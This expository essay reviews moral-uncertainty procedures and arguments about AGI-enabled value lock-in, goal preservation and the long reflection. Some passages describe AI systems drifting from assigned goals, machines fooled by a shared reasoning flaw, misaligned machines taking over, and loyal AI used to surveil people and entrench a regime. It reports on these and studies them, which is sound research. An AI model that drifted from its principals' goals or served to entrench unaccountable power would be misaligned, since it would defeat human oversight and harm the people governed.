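Someone who is unsure which moral view is right could also imagine representatives of each view negotiating. Bostrom (2009) sketched this idea, which he was developing with Ord, and called it a metaphor that wasn't exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes it more fully. Each moral theory has delegates in an imagined parliament, in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker does what they decide. Unlike Yudkowsky's procedure, this one represents theories rather than people.

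The simplest alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, but this can let a minority view decide. Suppose you are 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, split equally among ten versions, and you give the other 10% to egoism, the view that people should only pursue their own interests. Egoism is then your most likely single theory, at 10% against 9% for each version of utilitarianism, so you would have to follow it even when the action it required was wrong under all ten versions. In the parliament, the ninety utilitarian delegates can vote together against the ten egoists.

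Newberry and Ord favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Under ordinary voting, a party with 51% of the delegates could ignore everyone else. Under the lottery it would lose 49% of the time, so it has a reason to look for a compromise. Delegates can propose new options or trade votes on one issue for votes on another. Because a lottery might select something almost everyone rejects, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. The delegates can stay ignorant of this because they are imaginary, whereas real politicians would notice.

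Suppose a world government has to decide whether people may farm animals for meat and whether they may copy their own minds. It gives 40% credence to a view based on individual liberty, 35% to one based on animal welfare and 25% to a traditional religious view. Each view's delegates divide ten points between the two issues according to how much each matters to them. The points measure an issue's importance only relative to the other issue within the same view.

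| View | Delegates | Farming animals | Copying minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 40 | Allow (1 point) | Allow (9 points) |
| Animal welfare | 35 | Ban (9 points) | Ban (1 point) |
| Tradition | 25 | Allow (5 points) | Ban (5 points) |

A government that followed the most credible view would allow both practices. If the delegates voted on each issue without bargaining, they would allow farming by 65 votes to 35 and ban copying by 60 to 40.

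But the liberty and animal-welfare delegates can both do better by making a deal. The liberty delegates vote to ban farming, an issue they care little about, and in return the animal-welfare delegates vote to allow copying. This gives each side a 75% chance of winning on the issue it cares about most. The liberty delegates' expected score rises from 4.25 points (0.65 × 1 + 0.40 × 9) to 7, and the animal-welfare delegates' from 3.75 to 7.

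The traditional delegates can't break up this deal. If they offered to vote with the animal-welfare delegates on both issues, those delegates could expect only 6 points. If they made the same offer to the liberty delegates, those delegates could expect only 6.5. The parliament therefore bans farming and allows copying, each by 75 votes to 25.

This result reflects how much is at stake for each view without a common scale for comparing them. One weakness of the trick is that the traditional delegates get nothing, though a real lottery would have given them a 25% chance on each issue. The option with the most votes wins, so bargaining helps a minority only if someone needs its votes.

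The deal also depends on the parliament settling both issues together. If it voted on farming years before copying and treated the votes separately, the delegates could not trade. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate votes can lead to a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Deciding everything at once would solve this, but nobody could work out the answer. Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

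*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to voting among moral theories. Suppose a voting rule involves no chance, never picks an option that every theory ranks below another, and never lets a third option affect the choice between two others. If there are at least three options, one theory must then dictate every choice. The designers therefore have to decide which of these conditions to give up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make the negotiation more precise by treating it as a bargaining problem. In the standard solution, by the mathematician John Nash, the parties maximize the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. This requires specifying what happens if the talks fail, and a party that would do well without a deal can demand more.

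Newberry and Ord mostly discuss individual choices, such as what to order for dinner. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that a powerful AI could simulate a moral parliament to decide how to act, but warns that this wouldn't guarantee good results. The AI would assign delegates according to how likely people think each moral theory is to be true. But people disagree about these likelihoods too, so someone would have to decide how to combine their opinions.

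### Is the procedure itself a choice of values?

Critics can object that every such procedure already contains a morality. Yudkowsky concedes this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also accepts that different reasonable starting rules might lead to different final results.

Who is included at the start could matter a great deal. Bostrom asks whether to count embryos, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds. Living adults could begin the process and admit others later, but whether they do may depend on how much agreement the rules require. Suppose that after extrapolation 60% of people want to give animals a say and 40% firmly oppose it. If a simple majority is enough, animals gain a say and can influence every later rule. If the rules require 75%, animals stay out, and the 60% can't lower the threshold because that also takes 75%. Yudkowsky noticed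 a problem of this kind within two days of writing his paper. He feared that strict rules about agreement would preserve the programmers' mistakes, and decided that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the procedure completely.

The idealisation is not neutral either. People who trust argument will think that more information and faster thinking improve a person's judgement. A monk might think that prayer and obedience improve it more, and a Confucian might put ritual and a good upbringing first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating human preferences as the basis of ethics or alignment. *Position* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's proposal, calling it "volitional all the way down", because what humanity would want remains the only test of whether an answer is correct.

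Yudkowsky answers that idealisation has to begin with people as they are. We can ask what someone would mean by "wiser" if they knew more, then use their answer to ask the question again. We can't start by asking what they would mean if they were wiser, because we would already need a definition of the word to make them so. His approach avoids this circle, but it means improving people's knowledge before their wisdom.

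The founders also have to decide how far to extrapolate. If they go only as far as people would readily accept today, they will keep most of today's prejudices, but if they go much further, the result may make no sense to anyone now alive. Yudkowsky would let our moderately idealised selves decide whether to trust selves extrapolated much further, so the first stopping point determines which selves make that decision.

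A moral parliament raises the same difficulties. Delegates can't represent a view that nobody has thought of yet, and giving each view a share in proportion to our credence in it is a judgement about fairness. Simulated bargaining between people also rests on moral assumptions. In one experimental prompt from *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), an AI model has to list everyone involved in a situation, simulate a negotiation for mutual benefit, and treat the outcome as the moral answer, setting aside any other morality it has learned. This procedure rules out from the start the view that a promise should be kept even when everybody would gain from breaking it.

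The best reply is that a procedure can be less partial than a creed without being neutral. Two children who share a cake by letting one cut and the other choose are assuming that the shares should be roughly equal, a value that a believer in the rights of the firstborn would reject. But neither child gains an advantage by proposing this rule, as they would by proposing "I get the cake". Yudkowsky applies a similar test when he says that he will delete your name from any advice you give him before he reads it. Founders who write in their own creed fail this test badly, while those who count everyone alive do much better but still favour the living over people who don't exist yet.

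A more impartial procedure may also win support from people who could never agree on a creed. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept extrapolated volition. Each thinks their own beliefs are true, and so expects everybody to adopt them after learning more and thinking without prejudice. Their agreement might prevent a war over who builds the machine. But at least one of them is wrong about the outcome and may feel cheated by it. It would be hard to tell the loser that the result is binding, since Yudkowsky says that extrapolated volition has no moral authority.

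Some later writers doubt that the result would satisfy both sides. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which a religious fundamentalist and an atheist accept each other's arguments and stop trying to impose their moralities, and criticises the assumption that there is one hidden goal everyone would agree on. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. If people's views wouldn't converge, Yudkowsky's machine would do very little, which is safer than forcing an answer but leaves humanity without the help it was built to give.

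The 2023 paper *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* supports procedures on different grounds. It argues that the goal given to an all-powerful system will probably become humanity's future, so anyone who thinks humanity should choose its own future should let humanity choose the goal. This is a strong argument against letting a few founders write the creed. But it doesn't show which procedure best expresses humanity's will, and different procedures can give answers that differ as much as the three results for farming and copying did.

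If every procedure contains some values, the founders could state a few of them openly. *Position* proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, which not even humanity's extrapolated wishes could override. It argues that almost any set of goals needs these four to succeed, so requiring them doesn't favour one final aim over another. The argument is convincing for accuracy, because extrapolating what people would want if they knew more requires getting the facts right. It is weaker for lawfulness if the singleton writes its own laws. A ban on deception might also rule out kind lies that idealised people would approve of, and *Position* accepts this.

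*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also argues for making the values explicit, by asking people what they care about and combining their answers into a target that the public could audit for mistakes before the system acted on them. Yudkowsky's procedure leaves that check to one judge with an off switch, but it could discover values that no living person would have thought to mention.

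Founders who can't agree on a procedure might run several and average the results. They would then have to choose the weights, and another commenter on KatjaGrace's post pointed out that this has just "pushed the uncertainty up one level". They could instead act only where every reasonable version gives the same answer, but they would still have to decide which versions are reasonable. Where the answers differed, existing arrangements would stay in place, which would be better for people who are content with them than for farm animals.

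## Whether values could be held unchanged for millions of years

Founders who agreed on a creed or a procedure would still have to make it last, and no government has managed that for long. To have even odds of surviving a million years, a regime would need to keep its chance of failing in any given year to about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023; a version appeared on the EA Forum in October 2022) that AGI would make such stability technically possible. They go through the reasons states have fallen or changed their values and try to show that AGI could remove each one.

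### Why past regimes did not last

A world government would have no foreign rivals to fear or envy. Many past states fell to invaders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Foreign rivals can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

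Rulers also die, and their successors have different ideas. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A dictator who never grows old can still lose a war or a coup, so ending ageing would achieve little while those risks remain. AGI might help to end human ageing, and AI systems themselves don't age.

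New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and people probably became more accepting of hierarchy as a result. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important, a point known as technological maturity. They might stop earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it.

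Finally, states fall to revolts, usually because soldiers and police join the rebels or stand aside. A regime with loyal machines to defend and supply it wouldn't need anyone's cooperation.

All this requires solving the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that nobody has a solution, but think lock-in needs only an easier version of it. The machines would need to be only about as intelligent as humans, with values close to the founders'. A dominant institution could also ban competing systems, which would give it time to use slow and expensive methods. If people build AGI without solving the problem, the three writers expect misaligned machines to take over, so human politics wouldn't go on as before.

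### Storing values in minds

Texts preserve values badly because their authors can't write down enough. We still read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about technologies they never saw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore store values in minds that can answer new questions. The founders might copy their own brains onto computers, or discuss hard cases with an AI system until it could predict their judgements. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

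A computer stores a mind as a string of bits (ones and zeros), and radiation occasionally flips one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset any copy that differs from the majority. In the EA Forum discussion, Finnveden estimated how many copies would keep a petabyte (8 quadrillion bits) intact for a billion years. He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, and that the computer resets the copies daily.

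| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million bits in the petabyte are wrong |
| 5 | There is a 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

Extra copies help so much because an error then requires several rare accidents on the same day. With three copies, at least two must flip, and the chance of that is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 7 × 10⁻²².

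This method doesn't help if an earthquake destroys the whole computer, so Finnveden also imagines five sites across the Earth, with 25 copies in all. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and engineers replace any failed site within a day, the chance that all five fail together in a billion years is about 0.04%. A commenter asked whether so much duplication would weaken a civilisation against its competitors. Finnveden replied that it would take few resources if only a few crucial files needed this protection, such as the minds of the decision-makers.

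The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently and that somebody keeps replacing the hardware. A world war or a faulty update could damage every site at once. Natural disasters are less of a threat. Asteroids and volcanoes endanger humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

### Applying old values to new cases

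Even a perfectly preserved mind may change once it starts running. Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers might be able to build an AI system that isn't subject to the first three, but it has to learn about the world to be useful. If its goal were stored in a separate file, learning wouldn't change that goal. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI systems are similar, any new experience might change their values.

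The concepts in a goal can also stop applying clearly as the world changes. Suppose a machine has to preserve democracy, and a voter makes a thousand copies of her mind. The machine must decide whether each copy gets a vote, and the founders may never have considered the question.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's solution is to give the least power to the systems that have learned and acted the most. When a hard case arises, the institution starts an unaltered copy of the original mind, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a judgement. It can also start several copies and give them the evidence in different orders. If the order changes the verdict, something has probably gone wrong. Systems that need long experience, such as engineers, would work under copies that know less but can block anything dangerous. The institution would also test its systems in simulated emergencies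 and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

Resetting minds in this way might seriously harm them if they have moral standing. The three writers acknowledge this, but they want to know both what an unscrupulous government could do and what a decent one would do.

To remove random drift, they suggest a majority vote. Suppose five copies judge a case, and each has an independent 1% chance of departing from the founders' values. The majority goes wrong only if at least three copies do:

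10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

At a rate of about one mistake in 100,000 cases, an institution that decided one case a year would still make about ten mistakes in a million years. With eleven copies, the rate would fall to about one in 2.3 billion cases.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of one mind are unlikely to err independently. Suppose a tenth of each copy's mistakes come from a weakness they all share. All five then fail together once in 1,000 cases, about a hundred times as often as the calculation above predicts, and using a thousand copies would not lower that rate. This doesn't refute Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who recommend voting only as a safeguard against effectively random drift, but it means their scheme depends on finding the shared weaknesses some other way.

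Today's AI systems have many shared weaknesses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave an answer that differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items. If the models had erred independently, this would have happened less than once. (People often disagreed about these items too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.) A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n voters into a number of independent votes:

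n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent voters. Adding voters can never raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1 count as about ten.

An institution could try to make its judges less alike. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this in competition mathematics by giving copies of one model different reasoning strategies, and concluded that it doesn't work. Using different models may help only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared pairs of models by reading their internal activity. Pairing models from different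 families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the two models still both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and a second way of reading the models showed no improvement.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself, but the test misses a model that gets both backwards, because its answers are consistent. An institution in the distant future would have the same difficulty, since nobody would have the correct answers about the founders' values to check against.

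Fresh copies are also vulnerable because they need to read about what happened before they were switched on. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal over 30 steps. In the 2025 *Technical Report* that introduced the simulation, every agent had drifted to some extent. But when the newer models took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o-mini that had drifted, several continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments. Memory can cause problems even without a bad predecessor. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that agents become less reliable as their stored memories change, although the underlying model stays the same.

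Other evidence suggests more stability. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, in one case through more than 100 rewrites. But this shows only what the models wrote, and they might have acted differently. All these experiments also used systems that nobody had designed to last, whereas a dominant institution could spend centuries improving its own systems.

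In the forum discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai described how a fixed goal could go wrong without anyone noticing. In his example, a civilisation has locked in the aim of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in the way all the civilisation's machines reason, and the new design actually produces something else. The machines would vote for the change and still believe they were pursuing pleasure. The founders could lock in one particular design instead, but that design might be a mistake.

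Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it, and he guessed that a competent and open-minded civilisation would usually get things right in the end. He said a civilisation could also forbid all its machines to do anything resembling philosophy, though he called this a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that philosophy could be separated from engineering, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought that if the only way to lock in values wasted 99% of what the universe could offer, knowing this would matter more than knowing that lock-in was possible.

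### Suppressing rivals

An institution whose machines stayed loyal could still lose power to somebody else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic power could keep it, because it could make far more loyal AI systems than there are people. In the extreme case, it could assign one to watch each person. At 2022 prices, about $10 an hour rented eight chips that together could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain, and computing usually gets cheaper.

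The institution might need much less surveillance. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It could probably let them say what they liked, since critics without weapons couldn't overthrow it. It could even let them vote to change the system. But if some arguments could corrupt its machines, it would have reason to suppress them. It might also have to ban any AI more capable than its own, because its own AI couldn't reliably recognise a plot it didn't understand.

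The three writers are least sure about hacking, because a centralised system might fail everywhere at once. The other exception is an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than the institution when the two met. The writers cite models suggesting that such a meeting is probably billions of years away.

### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing information and suppressing rivals solid. They are less certain that AI systems would keep pursuing the original goal, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

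They are most confident that values could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. To last a trillion years, it would have to develop space travel and leave before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, and it might encounter aliens or unknown physical events. Setting aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider their estimate of at least a 20% chance fairly robust.

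These are estimates of what people could do with AGI, and the three writers don't claim that anyone will do it. Hardly anybody might build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change, or most people might reach similar values after enough thought, so that it would matter less who held power early on. The writers also don't claim that stability would take great effort. Values might settle by themselves if invention ended, people stopped dying, and AI served every goal equally well.

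### Lock-in escape velocity

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill accepts most of this argument and adds other ways early choices could have permanent effects. One is immortality. If Stalin could have copied his mind onto a computer, he might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, however, that copies of a person can come into conflict because each pursues its own happiness, and each Stalin might want to be in charge.

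People may also learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A zealot could make himself incapable of doubting his religion, and others might remove their doubts because their community expected it. Smaller changes could last too. Someone who gives himself the desire to obey a teacher, and the desire to keep wanting that, will probably never undo the change.

Assadi thought strong defences might shield separate communities from competition, but they could also make the division of power among those communities permanent. MacAskill thinks the distances between stars might give defenders a permanent advantage, unlike the temporary one that castles and trenches gave them. He estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, fast probes to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. If the first to reach each star system kept it, whoever was strongest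 when the probes left might own most of the universe forever.

Rulers wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. A world government that could secure its power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible to reach, because AGI may arrive within a few years or decades.

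If a government's first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, 17 terms will last 1.3 million years. With a 10% chance of losing power in each term, the government would have a 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, chance of lasting that long. If the risk instead halved with each new term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have an 81% chance of never losing power. But a ruler who is secure for ten years may not find a way to stay secure for the next 20, and past rulers have usually failed to.

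MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events this century changed the odds to 79 to 21, in either direction, the variance would fall by about a third, to 1,660. On this estimate, much would become settled, but the worse future could still come about.

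### Whether a complex system can keep its goals

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball rolling at random may eventually drop into the hole and stay there. But he leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve. Advanced AI may be a society of many interacting systems, with no single place where its goals are stored. Its goals would change as its members changed, just as a country's do. Computers also make goals easier to edit, so without strong precautions AI might make goals drift faster.

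An AI could also corrupt its values by rewriting itself. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which rewrites itself a billion times is almost certain to go wrong unless it can prove that each change is safe. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goal, this would happen about a thousand times. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are possible for the kind of AI people are now building, whose workings are hard to interpret.

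He also thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if, after billions of years of life on Earth, ours were the values that lasted. A small mammal 50 million years ago might have noticed that tails were getting longer and predicted that this would continue forever. This argument is a good reason to start from a low estimate of the chance that our values will last, but it is weaker if people can copy minds exactly, which no earlier species could do.

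Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that a stable singleton is impossible. In its account, a value changes the world until the value no longer fits it, and the article gives the eighteenth-century American idea of liberty as an example. A large power also needs separate departments, whose practical interests conflict even if they agree on ultimate aims. Once the power has no external enemies, the departments have no reason to cooperate and will fight for control. Finally, the article cites theorems by Kurt Gödel and others on the limits of what formal systems can prove about themselves, and the failure of Yudkowsky's institute to design an agent with provably stable values.

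The theorems don't establish the conclusion. An agent may be very stable even if it can't prove that it will stay that way, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on testing and backup systems rather than proof. The argument about departments is based on human organisations, whose members have their own careers and loyalties. Machines built to share one goal might not behave the same way. The point about concepts is stronger. The institution could keep its original judges, but as the world became stranger, there might be no clear answer to what the founders would have wanted.

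A civilisation willing to stagnate can avoid most of these problems, because it never has to improve its machines or interpret its values in an unfamiliar world. One that keeps learning faces a greater risk of drift, so it seems much harder to preserve values for a million years in a society that most people would want to live in than in a static one.

### From possible to probable

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill expects people in power to try again once they have better tools. Ageless rulers would have a selfish reason to try, because they could enjoy their power for longer. Even rulers who only wanted to survive the upheaval that AGI might cause could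 build surveillance systems that their successors would keep.

Groups that disagree might lock in a compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that advanced AI might let countries make commitments they could never go back on. Two governments that didn't trust each other could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty that neither could later break.

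Lock-in may also become more likely as time passes. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues that a society that stays open can change its mind in any later year, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to achieve it. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 63% after 1,000 years and 99% after 5,000. But the yearly chance need not stay constant, and an open society that knew about the danger could try to reduce it.

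Karnofsky thinks technology could remove ageing, natural disasters and disorder as causes of change more easily than it could remove competition between societies. He therefore describes two alternatives to deliberate lock-in. Competition might fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, much as Bostrom feared, or people might deliberately protect diversity to keep the future unpredictable. He is "far from confident" in this analysis.

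Even without a dominant government, the distribution of power might become stable. Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that machines could represent their owners' values more faithfully than children or employees do. Someone with 1% of the world's wealth might then keep about 1% of its influence indefinitely. Tomasik replies that this holds only on average, because some investments fail and wars destroy some countries' wealth but not others'. Coalitions also form against whoever is getting too rich or strong. Christiano agreed that shares could vary a great deal, and didn't think his argument was very likely to be right.

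Values could also become locked in without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a population's norms change when people use AI often. The researchers warn that lock-in is a particular risk when developers' alignment methods don't adapt as people's values change.

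## Whether to keep values open: moral error, the long reflection and its critics

If AGI lets a government preserve its values for millions of years, the mistakes in those values will last too. The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our values probably contain at least one terrible mistake. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, such as slavery or the Holocaust. He thinks people can take part in one without knowing it, since some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the world.

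### Mistakes we can't see

Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every past society oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, exploited foreigners, or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible were proud of what they did. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet they thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had given up human sacrifice. We are in much the same position, because we can see how much we have improved but not how much we still get wrong. Williams expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

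We are counting these errors by our own standards, which the argument tells us to distrust, but this objection doesn't restore much confidence. Either our standards are good enough to condemn the past, in which case nearly every earlier society went badly wrong while feeling sure of itself, or they aren't, and we have gone wrong ourselves.

His second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% sure, for each of 15 practices such as abortion, imprisonment and our neglect of the world's poor, that it isn't a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams thinks the true chance is lower, because the full list would be longer and some errors exclude one another, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If no two of the 15 errors could occur together, the chance that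 we had made none would be 25%.

But errors can also occur together, because one false principle may justify many practices. If the 15 judgements were either all right or all wrong, the chance that we had made no error would stay at 95%. The percentages are also invented. The argument still has force if several of our doubts are roughly independent, and it isn't obvious that the treatment of animals, the length of prison sentences and the duty to help foreigners all depend on one principle.

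We can't avoid moral error by giving up every practice that might be wrong, because giving one up may also be wrong. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, Americans have tolerated about a million killings a year. If they have no such right, perhaps a million women a year make great sacrifices to raise children they hadn't planned because they wrongly learned from their culture that they must. Similarly, a country can fight too many foreign wars, or fight too few and fail to rescue people from tyrants. We may also be wrong about something nobody has thought to question.

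Williams therefore recommends preparing for a discovery whose content we don't yet know. Researchers would need to make progress in ethics and science, and their results would have to reach decision-makers. A society would also need savings and flexibility to act on what it learned. If a town's residents can get around only by car, for example, they would have to rebuild almost all of it to give up cars.

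Laws can be inflexible too. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, even through a later amendment. The states never ratified it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong about slavery. He would rather legislatures used sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. Jefferson wanted something similar for every law.

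Williams addresses the argument to moral realists, but an antirealist could restate it in terms of what we would condemn after more thought. The argument also poses a problem for anyone who hopes to wait and then lock in the right values, because the people who end the waiting will have the same record of error behind them and may be just as confident as the Romans were.

### The long reflection

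MacAskill draws a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future*, urging us to make "as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in" (quoted by Hanson on Overcoming Bias). According to Joshua Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, his reason is that later generations will probably have greater insight than we do. MacAskill also argues that if everyone could be sure nobody would lock in their values, rival groups would have less reason to race for control, and so less reason to neglect safety or use force.

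In the meantime, he wants societies to avoid smaller lock-ins, try different political systems, and protect the kinds of free speech that help better ideas spread. He points out that a culture can also spread through conquest, immigration or high birth rates, none of which shows that its values are better.

The most ambitious version of this idea is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have both promoted. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level. It would then debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "a million years". In a research agenda reproduced in MichaelA (2020), *Quotes about the long reflection*, the Global Priorities Institute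 at Oxford suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years and thought people might enhance their intelligence to help.

In an online discussion in 2026, Ord said he had calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future, though he thought thousands of years would be about right. He also said he had always imagined the long reflection taking place before anyone built a superintelligence. People would use narrower and safer tools, such as theorem-proving software, and would postpone the riskiest technologies until they understood them.

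Ord was replying to Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), which argues that "reflection" is the wrong word because it implies that people only need more time to think. Dai believes that we are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, that flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead us, and that we care far more about status than we admit. He draws hope from the moral progress that people have somehow made anyway over a very long period. Ord largely agreed, and said he wouldn't set up any formal structure for the reflection, since philosophers had made progress for three thousand years without one.

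Ord wants humanity to become safe before it reflects on its values. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai replies that humanity can't be safe until it has corrected most of its flaws, because overconfident people might end the reflection early or make a mistake they could never reverse.

### When waiting helps

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A society can lock in its present values now, or wait and lock in whatever values it holds later. Its present values are wrong with probability q. If they are wrong, waiting corrects them with probability c. If they are right, waiting spoils them with probability d. The chance of locking in the right values is:

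now: 1 − q

after waiting: (1 − q)(1 − d) + qc

Waiting is better when qc is greater than (1 − q)d, which means that it is more likely to correct an error than to introduce one. Let c be 0.3 and d be 0.1:

| Chance that present values are wrong (q) | Chance of locking in right values now | Chance after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 84% |

With these values of c and d, waiting helps only if q is above 0.25. A society that accepted Williams's figure of 46% for having made no catastrophic mistake would have a q of 0.54, so it should wait.

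Each additional period of waiting brings a smaller gain. A second period of the same kind raises the society's chance of being right from 60% to 66%, but no number of further periods can raise it above 75%. At that level, the society loses good values as often as it corrects bad ones. A reflection lasting a million years would therefore be no better than a much shorter one unless people also became less likely to abandon values that were right. They might manage this by keeping good records of their old arguments, so that they could return to a view they had given up by mistake.

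The model treats every wrong set of values as equally bad. If waiting mostly corrected atrocities and mostly introduced small errors, it could be worth doing even when q was low. The model also leaves out the good that people could do in the meantime by acting on values that are already right. And the society has to estimate q for itself. A zealot who puts it at 0.01 will see no point in waiting, as zealots in every past age would have. Williams's inductive argument gives them a reason to choose a higher figure, though they probably wouldn't accept it.

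The table's most important omission is the risk that somebody else may act first. Suppose that while an open society waits, people with bad values have a probability r of seizing power and locking those values in. In the first row, waiting then gives a 60% × (1 − r) chance of ending up with the right values, which is better than the 50% chance from acting now only if r is below one in six. In the second row, waiting was already the worse choice, and any such risk makes it worse.

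### The lock-in paradox

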